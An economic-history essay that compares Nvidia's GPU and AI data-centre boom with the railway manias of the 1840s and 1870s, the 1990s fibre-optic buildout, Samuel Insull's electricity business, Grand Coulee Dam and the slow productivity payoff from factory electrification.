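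The CPUs of that period were badly suited to neural networks. A CPU fetches data through a narrow channel to memory, and multiplying large matrices quickly fills it. AI programs that followed logical rules ran well on the same machines and in the programming languages that most AI researchers knew, so those programs got more attention.

On this argument, existing capacity helps determine which uses are developed. Once millions of cheap GPUs exist, ideas that rely on multiplying matrices are easier and cheaper to test than ideas that don't. Hooker cites capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, which ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. Chip makers reinforce this preference by designing for uses that already sell, because a new chip pays for itself only if its use lasts more than about three years.

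This is partly good news for anyone investing in general capacity, because researchers will adapt their ideas to whatever hardware is cheap and plentiful. But for the same reason, a successful use does not show that the money went into the best kind of machine. Hooker admits it is hard to know which ideas would have succeeded on different hardware.

Hooker goes too far in calling neural networks an "entirely unimagined use case" for GPUs. Nvidia may not have imagined it, but AI researchers had wanted such hardware for decades. In the early 1980s the essay collection *Parallel Models of Associative Memory* argued that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. One of its editors was Geoffrey Hinton, who was on the winning ImageNet team 30 years later. Hooker's own references include attempts in 2004 and 2006, before CUDA's release, to run neural networks on GPUs.

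Demand for computing power was strong enough that researchers with money tried alternatives to GPUs. *Building high level features*, a 2012 paper from a team including Google researchers, reported that people had to shrink their data and networks to finish training in a practical time. The team instead spread the work over 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* called this "scaling out" across many machines. Its own team "scaled up" with GPUs and needed only a few of them for a similar task. Large neural networks would therefore probably have arrived without gaming cards, but later, and at first only in organizations as rich as Google.

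Nvidia built its graphics chips without knowing they would be used for AI, but some researchers already knew what they would do with that much computing power and could not afford it. They were unsure whether large neural networks would work, and they could find out by experiment once the machines were cheap. Nvidia's success is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for building capacity first and hoping for uses. It supports the more limited rule that capacity is a better investment when capable people are already struggling without it. Even then, success is not guaranteed. Many AI researchers of the 1980s wanted machines designed for logical rules, and Japan's government paid for a large programme to build them, but the machines never found a big market.

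### From CUDA to the data centre

Six years passed between CUDA's unveiling and the ImageNet result, and by then most of the first CUDA cards were obsolete. This did not matter much, because gamers had already bought and used them. The software lasted, and a growing number of people knew how to use it. Nvidia could wait because each generation of its chips had a use that customers would pay for from the day it went on sale.

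Large revenue took longer still. In fiscal 2017, a decade after CUDA's release, data centres brought Nvidia about $0.8 billion, or 12 per cent of its sales. Data-centre revenue first overtook gaming revenue for a single quarter in mid-2020, helped by Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. It first did so for a full year in fiscal 2023, about 16 years after CUDA's release.

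Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier and 33 times its revenue for the whole of fiscal 2011. Data centres supplied $107.6 billion (93 per cent). Gaming is now a small part of the business, but it has grown too. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion* gives gaming sales for one quarter of 2025 that exceed the whole company's $4.0 billion in fiscal 2012.

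Nvidia has kept much of the money as profit. Its gross margin in the latest quarter was 74.8 per cent, and its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of sales. That puts it closer to Intel in the 1990s than to the memory makers, whose customers could easily switch to another supplier. Just over half of its revenue, $60.1 billion, came from hyperscalers, which are companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centres and rent out computing.

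Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times the latest quarter's revenue. Sales to gamers could not cover those commitments if data-centre orders fell.

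## Railways and optical fibre: networks built ahead of their traffic

Nvidia could sell each generation of its chips to gamers while other uses developed. Companies that build railways or lay long-distance cables have no such customers, and they must spend most of the money before they carry anything. But they know what their networks are for. People travelled by coach and sent coal by canal before there were railways, and they were already phoning and sending data before the fibre boom of the late 1990s. The builders were betting on how much traffic would come and how soon.

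### Britain's railway mania

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, Britain's first modern passenger line, opened in 1830. Promoters rushed to copy it in the mid-1830s, and Parliament authorised 59 new railways. Their shares soon collapsed, but the companies finished the lines, traffic came, and investors who had held on did well. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes this as a wildly speculative but profitable mania. The public also learned to distrust sceptics, because those who had called the first railways a bubble seemed to have been wrong.

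A much larger boom began in 1843, after good harvests and while interest rates were low. Companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage it authorised shows how much promoters hoped to build. Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The table uses figures from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

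| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 4.5 | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 11.4 | 1,890 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 1.7% | 7,336 | 15.0 | 2,045 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 1.4% | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

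In 1847, the peak year, private investors put more than twice as much into railways as Britain spent on its armed forces. Much of this money came after enthusiasm had gone, because shareholders had already spent so much on half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them for nothing.

Hardly anyone forecast revenue for the whole industry, but Odlyzko added up investors' hopes for individual lines. Enthusiasts imagined 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway by about 1850. Promoters promised around £2,000 of revenue a mile, which looked modest because existing lines were earning £2,500, and many investors hoped for £3,000. Those hopes implied about £60 million a year, which was more than 10 per cent of GDP and as much as the government collected in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was a quarter of the £60 million. The country could not have supplied enough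 traffic for all the lines to meet their forecasts, even though a promoter could defend the forecast for almost any one of them.

Promoters forecast a railway's traffic by hiring "traffic takers" to count the coaches, carts and boats already using the route, then estimating from this what the railway would carry. The method had been very accurate in the 1830s, when most new lines competed only with roads and canals. But it did not account for competition between railways, so two companies planning lines between the same towns could both count the same passengers.

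Promoters also underestimated costs. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, found that new lines generally cost 50 to 100 per cent more than the promised £20,000 a mile and earned only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. In one bad case, the East Anglian Railway, the promoters expected to spend £764,400 and make a yearly profit of £58,506, or 7.7 per cent. By the end of 1848 they had spent £1.25 million on a shorter line than planned. The railway's revenue in 1855 was £46,694, or 3.7 per cent of that cost, from which it still had to pay for coal, wages and repairs.

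People later blamed the poor returns on fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who paid dividends to old shareholders out of new shareholders' money. Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the poor returns for a while but didn't cause them. Building costs stayed high after the crash, when investors were much more watchful, so corruption can't explain most of the overspending.

### What the shareholders earned

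Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, tracked shares in the railways that were already running when the boom began. With dividends included, £100 invested in them at the start of 1843 grew to about £190 by August 1845, then fell to £107 by the end of 1850, a 44 per cent loss for anyone who bought at the peak. The same £100 spread across 22 large companies in other businesses, such as banks, docks and insurers, would have grown to £157 by the end of 1850.

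Experienced businesspeople pledged much of the capital for new railways. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) examines Parliament's lists of the people who had signed up to fund new lines. Merchants had pledged about 31 per cent of the capital, and directors of existing railways 15 per cent. Women and clergymen, the usual examples of naive investors, had pledged only 1.2 per cent.

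Campbell argues that investors were short-sighted but rational. Judged by dividends at the time, railway shares looked overpriced in 80 of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. When Campbell allowed for how dividends changed over the following two years, no weeks looked overpriced, but when he allowed for six years of changes, 41 did. Investors apparently predicted dividends well for the next two years but badly after that. Odlyzko judges investors more harshly, because simple arithmetic with published figures would have shown that the expected revenue was impossible.

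Both agree that investors did not foresee the long-term decline. Two years of foresight is little use to anyone building a network, because a railway took several years to authorise and build, and then needed decades of traffic to earn back its cost.

The traffic eventually came. Britain had about 24,000 miles of railway in the early 1920s, within the range that enthusiasts had expected for 1850. Railway revenue reached £109 million in 1905, or 6 per cent of GDP. In 1845 a satirist wrote about a fictional railway through a Scottish valley too desolate to need one. By 1894 there were two railways in the valley that readers took to be the original.

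### The American boom and the crash of 1873

After the Civil War, the United States had a railway boom on nearly the same scale. The American network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, according to *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, an opinion article in *Fortune* by the historian Ahamed (2026). Construction spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5 per cent of GDP. Many of the new lines duplicated others or ran through thinly populated country, and by the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying a dividend.

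American railway companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds. A company can cut its dividend when traffic is lower than expected, but if it stops paying interest on its bonds, it is in default. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. He had raised only $14 million by the start of 1873, so he began lending the railway his own depositors' money. New York's largest banks cut off his credit on 18 September, his bank closed, and the stock exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, companies had stopped paying interest on a third of all American railway bonds.

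### What railways were worth to everyone else

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. He calculated what it would have cost to move the same goods by boat and wagon. If a ton of wheat cost $5 to send by rail and would have cost $8 by other means, for example, the railway saved $3. Fogel added up these savings, along with the lost value of farmland that farmers would have abandoned because it was too far from water. The total was surprisingly small, about 2.7 per cent of national output. Many economists treated this kind of figure as an upper limit, because people without railways would have adapted, for instance by digging more canals.

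In 2016 Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck tried a different method. Comparing counties that got a railway with counties that didn't is misleading, because a new line in Illinois also helps farmers in Nebraska who send grain through it. They therefore calculated each county's "market access". This is the sum of the populations of all other counties, with each population counting for less the more it costs to send goods there. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a city of 1 million people might count as

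1,000,000 / (1 + freight cost as a share of the goods' value)^4

The city counts as about 198,000 people if freight adds 50 per cent to the cost of the goods, and as 482,000 if a railway cuts that to 20 per cent.

Better access to markets makes farming more profitable, and because land is immobile, buyers bid up its price. Donaldson and Hornbeck measured how much farmland rose in value as access improved between 1870 and 1890, then recalculated every county's access with the railways removed. They estimated that farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value. That amounts to a yearly loss of 3.2 per cent of national output, only a little more than Fogel's figure.

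*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) reached a much larger figure by including factories' gains. American factories spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. Economists would normally expect factories to expand until that gap closed, but high mark-ups and difficulty borrowing could prevent this. When a railway opened new markets and a factory sold another $100 of goods, the country gained about $20 more than it used up. Fogel's method leaves out this gain because it assumes the extra goods are worth only what they cost to make.

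Including this gain roughly triples Fogel's estimate, to 8.2 per cent, if the American population would have been the same without railways. If fewer immigrants would have come, the loss from this effect alone is 27 per cent. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimate that the $8 billion invested in railways by 1890 gave the country a return of 48 per cent a year, of which the railways captured 7 per cent. This implies a private return of about 3.4 per cent a year, when American mortgages paid around 8 per cent.

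The 48 per cent seems to depend on the immigration scenario. American output in 1890 was about $12–15 billion, so a loss of 8.2 per cent would be $1.0–1.2 billion, or 12–15 per cent of the railways' capital. On that estimate, the railways kept about a quarter of the gain. The immigration scenario also measures only the loss to the United States and leaves out anything the missing immigrants would have added elsewhere. If the census missed some of the factories' costs, the gap of 20 cents is too large and so are both estimates. Still, on either estimate, most of the benefit went to people who had not paid for the track.

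### How a strand of glass carried more and more

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as flashes of laser light, and a long-distance cable contains many of them. Most of the cost of a land route goes on permissions and digging, so a company with an open trench has good reason to lay far more fibres than it needs. It can leave the spare fibres "dark", with no equipment at the ends, and light them later.

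In the early 1990s a strand of fibre usually carried one beam of light, and the fastest long-distance equipment sent 2.5 gigabits (billions of bits) a second. Engineers then found practical ways to send many laser beams of slightly different colours down the same strand, combining them at one end and separating them at the other, so that each colour was a separate channel. New amplifiers could strengthen all the colours at once, which made this affordable over long distances. By 2000, companies could buy equipment for 80 or more channels of 10 gigabits a second each. A strand that had carried 2.5 gigabits a second could then carry 800, or 320 times as much. If carriers had also laid five times as many strands, their potential capacity would have risen 1,600-fold.

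A company with an old fibre cable could therefore match a rival's new one by replacing the equipment at each end, without digging. Railway owners did not face this kind of competition, because nobody could make existing track carry 320 times as many trains.

According to the World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), capital spending by listed American telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Spending in 2000 equalled about 1.2 per cent of American GDP, while British railway investment in 1847 was about six times as large a share of Britain's GDP. The American figure for 2000 includes local and mobile networks. Odlyzko puts the total cost of the long-distance fibre networks at around $100 billion.

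### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Executives justified the spending by saying that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNET, the internet business of the telephone company WorldCom, and other companies and government reports repeated it. Traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but Odlyzko, then a researcher at Bell Labs, found that it otherwise roughly doubled each year. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the fibre and AI booms, puts measured growth at 70 to 150 per cent a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold if it doubles every year.

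| Growth rate | Traffic after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 13 times | 2,000 times | 310,000 times |
| 150 per cent a year | 2.5 times | 16 times | 98 times |
| Doubling every year | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 70 per cent a year | 1.7 times | 4.9 times | 14 times |

A simple calculation should have raised doubts that traffic could keep doubling every 100 days. Most homes went online through a telephone modem, which could receive at most 56,000 bits a second, or about 600 megabytes a day running nonstop. A household that started at 1 megabyte a day would have reached that limit in two and a half years at that rate. New users could add to the total, but each household could not go beyond the limit without a faster home connection, which other companies controlled. Railways had a similar problem getting people and goods to the station.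 They used horses, and demand for horses rose, although both supporters and opponents of railways had expected it to fall.

Kevin O'Hara, a co-founder of the fibre company Level 3, recalled spending about $110 million a week, according to *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*, an article on IEEE ComSoc's blog for communications engineers. Level 3's executives correctly expected video streaming and games to fill the network, but much of the country's new fibre sat unused for over a decade. Video absorbed much of it only in the early 2010s, long after Level 3's shares had fallen by 95 per cent.

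### The crash and the people who bought the cable

Equipment makers had helped to hide weak demand by lending customers the money to buy their products. Lucent alone had committed about $8.1 billion in such financing. When lenders lost confidence, telecommunications companies owed about $1 trillion, and 23 went bankrupt. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, failed in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had fraudulently recorded more than $3.8 billion of running costs as investment. Prices for long-distance capacity fell by around 90 per cent.

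The World Bank reports that only 2.7 per cent of fibre-optic lines were in use in 2002, a figure people often quote as a measure of waste. It doesn't explain how the lines were counted, and the result depends heavily on the method. A company that has lit 10 of its 100 strands and uses 20 of the 80 possible channels on each is using 10 per cent of its strands but only 2.5 per cent of its potential capacity. Even the share of strands exaggerates the waste, because the unlit ones added little to the cost of the trench and had no expensive equipment attached.

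The total length of fibre can mislead in the same way. *The Capex Cycle* says companies had laid more than 80 million miles of it in the United States by the early 2000s. Such totals count every strand separately, so a 100-mile cable with 200 strands adds 20,000 miles.

New owners bought much of the network cheaply. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for a controlling stake in Global Crossing. The Indian telephone company VSNL agreed in 2004 to buy Tyco's undersea cable network for $130 million, less than a tenth of what it had cost to build. A group of American universities acquired unused strands, known as dark fibre, for a research network, and from about 2005 Google bought dark fibre to connect its data centres. Level 3 survived and bought several of its rivals, including Global Crossing in 2011.

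### The case for productive bubbles

Some economists think society needs episodes like these. Carlota Perez set out the best-known version of this argument in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). As Wang and Chen summarise it, a new technology often goes through an installation phase of financial excess before industry fully absorbs it and productivity rises. In Perez's account, a crash usually separates installation from the second phase, deployment. Investors lose money, but the infrastructure remains, and governments and businesses gradually adapt their rules and working methods to it. The British case fits well, because a long period of fast growth began around 1850, just after the mania ended.

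William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that nobody can calculate the return on a really new technology in advance, so cautious investors will not pay for enough trial and error. Speculators will, because they hope to sell their shares at a profit long before the return is known. He thinks a bubble does the most good when people speculate in the shares of companies building something useful, and the most harm when banks lend heavily to fund the bubble.

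If American railways really earned 3.4 per cent for their owners and 48 per cent for the country, well-informed investors would have bought mortgages instead, and the country would have missed an excellent investment. Excessive optimism can get such projects built even though the builders keep little of the benefit. Harford (2025) similarly argues in *Are bubbles good, actually?* that without a mania, people may not pursue good ideas because competitors would soon copy them and take most of the profit.

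But there is no guarantee that investors will be optimistic to the right degree or about the right projects. Britain had another railway bubble in the 1860s. Odlyzko told Harford it was a disaster for investors, and he considers it debatable whether the social gains outweighed their losses. The boom of the 1830s, by contrast, produced useful lines and good returns for patient shareholders.

### What the bubbles cost

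Investors' losses are partly a transfer. If one person sells a share at £120 and it then falls to £20, the seller has gained what the buyer lost. Society's loss is the labour and materials that went into lines nobody needed yet. But transfers do harm when the losers can't afford them. Charlotte Brontë, whose railway shares had fallen from £120 to £20, wrote in 1849 that many people were "deprived almost of their daily bread". Campbell and Turner found that among Great Western Railway shareholders, women and inexperienced investors were more likely than others to have bought and sold at the wrong time.

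The damage to the wider economy depended heavily on who had lent the money. Railway building in the United States nearly stopped after 1873, and the economy contracted until 1879 by the usual dating, though economists dispute how severely. Britain also had a financial crisis in 1847, but a failed harvest contributed to it. The historian William Quinn told Harford that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as he thinks they did in the 1840s. The American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, although the losses in telecommunications were huge.

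It is harder to tell how much other investment the railways displaced. They took half of all British investment in 1847, yet by Odlyzko's figures investment outside railways rose from about £33 million in 1845 to £44 million in 1847, faster than prices. Critics had feared that the railways would leave too little capital for the rest of the economy. The railways did not simply take money from other businesses, though those businesses might have invested even more without the mania.

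The same money might also have bought a better railway. Quinn says the mania left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems, and that central planning, which much of Europe used, would have avoided this. But Odlyzko (2016) thinks a central plan would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because almost everyone in the 1840s, including any planners, had mistaken ideas about economic growth.

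Building too early is expensive even when the traffic eventually comes. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, a company that spends $100 on a cable and waits ten years for customers must recover $197. If the company goes bankrupt after two years and someone buys the cable for $10, the new owner needs to recover only about $17 when the customers arrive.

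## Electric power: finding customers for generators and dams

The owner of a power station, like the owner of a railway or a cable, spends most of the money before selling anything. The owner then owes interest whether or not customers use the plant. Electricity is also hard to store, so a station has to be large enough to meet demand in the busiest half-hour of the winter, and the owner can't later sell the electricity that idle generators could have produced.

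Suppose a station costs $200 per kilowatt of capacity, and interest and depreciation come to 10 per cent of that, or $20, a year. If customers use 20 per cent of the capacity on average, each kilowatt produces 1,752 kilowatt-hours a year (8,760 hours × 0.2), and the capital cost is 1.14 cents per kilowatt-hour. If average use doubles to 40 per cent without any new construction, each kilowatt produces 3,504 kilowatt-hours a year, and the capital cost halves to 0.57 cents per kilowatt-hour.

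### How Samuel Insull filled the idle hours

Samuel Insull came to the United States from England in 1881 to be Thomas Edison's secretary, and in 1892 he took over a small electricity company in Chicago. The plans for the city's 1893 World's Fair called for more electricity than all of Chicago used, according to the historian in PBS's *Interview with Loyola University Professor Harold Platt for Program Two*. About 20 power stations served 5,000 customers in a city of a million people, according to PBS.

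*The Development Of The Central Station Part 2*, in Scientific American Supplement, contains part of a lecture Insull gave to engineering students in 1898. The previous winter's peak demand had come at about half past four on 20 December and lasted less than half an hour. Roughly half of the plant ran for only about 100 hours in the year. Because so much equipment sat idle for most of the year, Insull called interest "by far the greatest item of cost".

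Customers differed greatly in how steadily they used electricity. Engineers measure this by the load factor, a customer's average use divided by their peak use. The load factors below are Insull's, most of them from Scientific American Supplement's *The Development Of The Central Station Part 3*. The last column uses the invented cost of $20 a year per kilowatt.

| Customer | Load factor | Equivalent hours of full use a year | Capital cost per kilowatt-hour |
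|---|---|---|---|
| Office building | 3.7% | 324 | 6.2¢ |
| Small clothing shop | 7% | 613 | 3.3¢ |
| Daytime saloon | 16% | 1,402 | 1.4¢ |
| Large dry goods store | 25% | 2,190 | 0.9¢ |
| Users of motors | 35% | 3,066 | 0.7¢ |
| All-night restaurant | 48% | 4,205 | 0.5¢ |

After adding fuel, wages and other costs, Insull calculated that the company would have to charge the office more than four times as much per unit as the restaurant to break even. He favoured a meter that recorded each customer's highest demand. Customers paid full price for the amount of electricity they would use in a set number of hours at that level, and much less for any further use, so steady users paid a lower average price.

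This was also a way to win business from customers' own generators. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that American factories still generated the power for 64 per cent of their electric motor capacity in 1909. Hausman and Neufeld (1989) consider price structure a major influence on whether an electricity company succeeded.

Customers whose demand peaks at different times can share the same part of the plant, although in the table each customer has a separate part. An ice maker who runs only at night needs no new generator, so any price above the cost of the extra coal and labour adds to the company's profit. Insull offered cheap power on these terms to ice makers and all-night restaurants. He also persuaded office buildings to replace their old lifts with electric ones, and he gave 10,000 electric irons to households that signed up for service, expecting them to add more appliances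 later.

Insull's largest customers were the tram and elevated railway companies. Platt says that their contracts allowed Insull to raise the money for the Fisk Street station, which opened in 1903 with a far larger steam turbine than its maker, General Electric, had built before. According to Platt, General Electric refused the risk and Insull took it. Insull (1916), in *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution*, recalled that the two companies shared the risk. If the turbine failed, General Electric would lose the cost of the machine, and his company would lose the cost of installing it and the missed business.

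Insull built only part of his system far ahead of demand. He told the students that a new electricity company should buy land and lay mains for many times its first year's sales, because adding them later would cost more. But he said it should order generating machinery with only a year or so of growth to spare. Machinery bought early could become outdated, as Insull soon found. Turbines improved so quickly that he scrapped the first four at Fisk Street and put in larger ones. The replacement cost more than $1 million, and he thought it had paid for itself in about three years.

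The company had once sold 2 kilowatt-hours a year for every dollar invested, and by 1916 it sold 13. Fuller use can't explain all of this, because the load factor, which was 40 or 41 per cent in 1916, would have had to start at about 6 per cent. Cheaper turbines probably account for much of the rest. Insull estimated that his company supplied 46 per cent of the power it could sell in Chicago, and that supplying all of it would raise the load factor to between 50 and 60 per cent and cut the capital cost per unit by about a third. He was arguing for his own monopoly, but the arithmetic was reasonable, since raising the load factor from 40 to 60 per cent does cut the capital cost per unit by a third.

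Insull had an easier task than Intel did in the 1990s. He sold electricity directly to its users, and he mostly promoted it for familiar jobs that it did better, such as lighting a room or moving a tram. He did less well when the use depended on a new product. He built electric delivery trucks and a network of garages to charge them, and he was briefly involved in battery-powered taxis, but petrol vehicles took over both markets.

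Customers gained from falling prices. By 1909 many middle-class households in Chicago, and some better-paid workers, could afford electric light. Investors had more mixed results. From 1912 Insull built a pyramid of holding companies, which owned shares in other companies, and sold stock door to door to his own customers. By 1929 the group apparently controlled about an eighth of the country's electricity. The pyramid collapsed in the Depression, leaving many small shareholders with worthless stock. A jury acquitted Insull of fraud. Commonwealth Edison, the company that supplied Chicago's electricity, survived. As with American railways in 1873, much of the damage came from how the owners had raised the money.

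### Grand Coulee, a dam far from any market

The Grand Coulee Dam, on the Columbia River in Washington state, had no large city nearby to supply. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams and irrigation works in the American West, began work on it in 1933. The Lake Roosevelt Forum says that in 1935 people saw its electricity mostly as a way to repay construction costs and pump water to farms.

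Critics doubted that anyone would buy the power. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Francis Culkin, a New York congressman, complaining that there was nobody to sell it to "except the jack rabbits and the rattlesnakes". *The Mystique of Grand Coulee Dam* (Pitzer, 1990) cites a 1934 trade magazine article that said only a miracle could use up the surplus, such as a war that would crowd the region with workers.

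In October 1940, with Europe at war, the government declared the dam a national defence project. A few days later, before the generators were finished, the federal agency that marketed the dam's power sold a large block of it to the Aluminum Company of America. Smelters make aluminium by passing a strong current through dissolved ore, and at the time each kilogram took roughly 20 kilowatt-hours. Smelters run day and night, so they have the high load factor that Insull had wanted from his customers.

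Grand Coulee Dam's first power plant began producing electricity in 1941, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. It powered aluminium production and Hanford, where the Manhattan Project, a programme with a fixed goal, made plutonium. The wartime newspaper article *Grand Coulee Dam Full of Water* reported that nearly 90 per cent of the dam's electricity was going into ships, chemicals, aluminium and other war goods. Meanwhile, the government put the irrigation work on hold, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Grand Coulee Dam "The Power of Water"*.

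Popular accounts later claimed that Grand Coulee Dam had powered the production of aluminium for 60 per cent of American planes and had won the war. Pitzer puts the share at about a third and notes that the decisive battles were over before the last two wartime generators started. Pitzer concludes that the war vindicated the dam, because it ended the argument about whether anyone would buy the power.

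### What if there had been no war?

The critics were right that nothing in the region in 1934 could have used so much electricity. The demand came later from the war, which the builders had not planned for, and even wartime demand required only part of the dam's planned capacity. The government stopped work on the second powerhouse in October 1942, and by February 1944 it had installed six of the 18 planned generators. It finished both powerhouses by 1951 and added a third in the late 1970s.

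This later growth suggests that the government would eventually have found customers for the dam's power anyway. But the war may have contributed to that growth, since Hanford kept making plutonium during the Cold War and the wartime smelters gave the region an aluminium industry it might otherwise have lacked. Without the war, the government would probably have had to attract users with low prices, as Insull did, and might have taken a decade or more to sell most of the power.

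A dam can go without customers for longer than most assets can. The concrete lasts for generations, and the owner can put off installing generators until there is demand for the power, much as a fibre company leaves strands dark. The government could also borrow cheaply. At 3 per cent interest, $100 borrowed to build a dam becomes a debt of $134 after ten years without income, compared with $197 at 7 per cent. A private company that had sold bonds to build Grand Coulee might well have defaulted before the customers came.

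The dam harmed some people regardless of demand for its power. It ended the salmon runs upstream, and its reservoir covered the historic Indian fishing grounds at Kettle Falls. Nearly 80 men died during construction.

The dam also came to be used for flood control, though its engineers had hardly designed it for that. Congress had listed flood control among the dam's purposes in 1935, but in 1943 the Bureau assigned only $1 million of the irrigation project's estimated $487 million cost to flood control and navigation. After a flood destroyed Vanport, Oregon, in 1948, the Bureau began managing the reservoir to reduce floods downstream.

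### Why electric motors did little for factories at first

Factories that bought electric power did not necessarily produce much more with it at first. The economic historian Paul David studied this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a response to Solow's remark about computers and productivity. David argued that computers in 1990 were at about the stage that dynamos (electric generators) had reached in 1900.

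The table shows the share of factory machinery that ran on electric motors alongside productivity figures that Devine reproduces, rescaled here so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Share of drive capacity from electric motors | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

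By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of the power in factories, but output per hour was growing no faster than before, and output per unit of capital was falling. Over the next decade output per hour rose by 72 per cent.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long steel shaft under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if only one machine was working. Friction in the shafts used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a broken shaft could stop a whole floor. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, whatever order the work required. Owners often built several storeys because very long shafts wasted too much power.

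Many early buyers replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, which was cleaner and easier to control, but left the rest of the factory unchanged. Factory owners next gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that workers could switch off a group they weren't using. This typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a factory's product, so the change saved less than 1 per cent of total cost.

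The large gains came from putting a motor on each machine. With no shafts overhead, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work and move them when the product changed. They could spread production over a single storey under a lighter roof, let in daylight, and run cranes along the ceiling. A breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

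Those reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and equipment salesmen repeated them, so they probably overstate what an ordinary factory could expect. They do show that some manufacturers understood the advantages 20 years before productivity surged.

The others had reasons to wait. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Individual motors also needed five to seven times the total capacity of shared ones, since each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and as late as 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models. Purchased electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914.

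Electricity companies tried to shorten the wait. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to plan and install them free of charge. Sarah Sheridan, who ran its sales department, used engineers to help sell the service. Detroit Edison was paying for complements that its customers needed, as Intel did when it supported software firms.

When factories finally changed, nearly all kinds of manufacturing benefited. David and Wright found that between 1919 and 1929 output grew more than 5 percentage points a year faster than inputs of labour and capital, after three decades in which the gap was less than 1 point. The gap widened in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

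Electricity was probably not the only cause of the boom. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour more carefully, hire better workers and keep them longer. Ford's assembly-line methods also spread in these years. Output per unit of capital rose more in industries that had electrified more, but nobody can say exactly how much of the boom electricity caused.

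### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business can lower its measured productivity before raising it. Suppose 100 workers each make $100 worth of goods a day. The owner takes ten of them off production to redesign the factory, and daily output falls from $10,000 to $9,000. Statisticians count the wages of all 100 workers but do not count the new design as output, so productivity appears to fall by 10 per cent. If the design is worth $1,000 for each day spent on it, the workers are as productive as before.

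When the ten return and the new layout raises output to $11,000, productivity appears to jump by 22 per cent. This exaggerates the improvement, because output is only 10 per cent higher than at the start, and part of that gain is a return on the uncounted design work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) names this pattern for its shape, a dip followed by a climb.

They applied the idea to American spending on computers and software since the late twentieth century. Since nobody records the value of new working methods directly, they inferred it from share prices. If investors valued a firm's computers and everything around them at several times what the computers cost, they treated the excess as hidden investment. They estimated that total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs of labour and capital, was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of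 2017 than official figures showed. The earlier working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), estimated a gap of 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004 and found that the effect of AI was small but growing.

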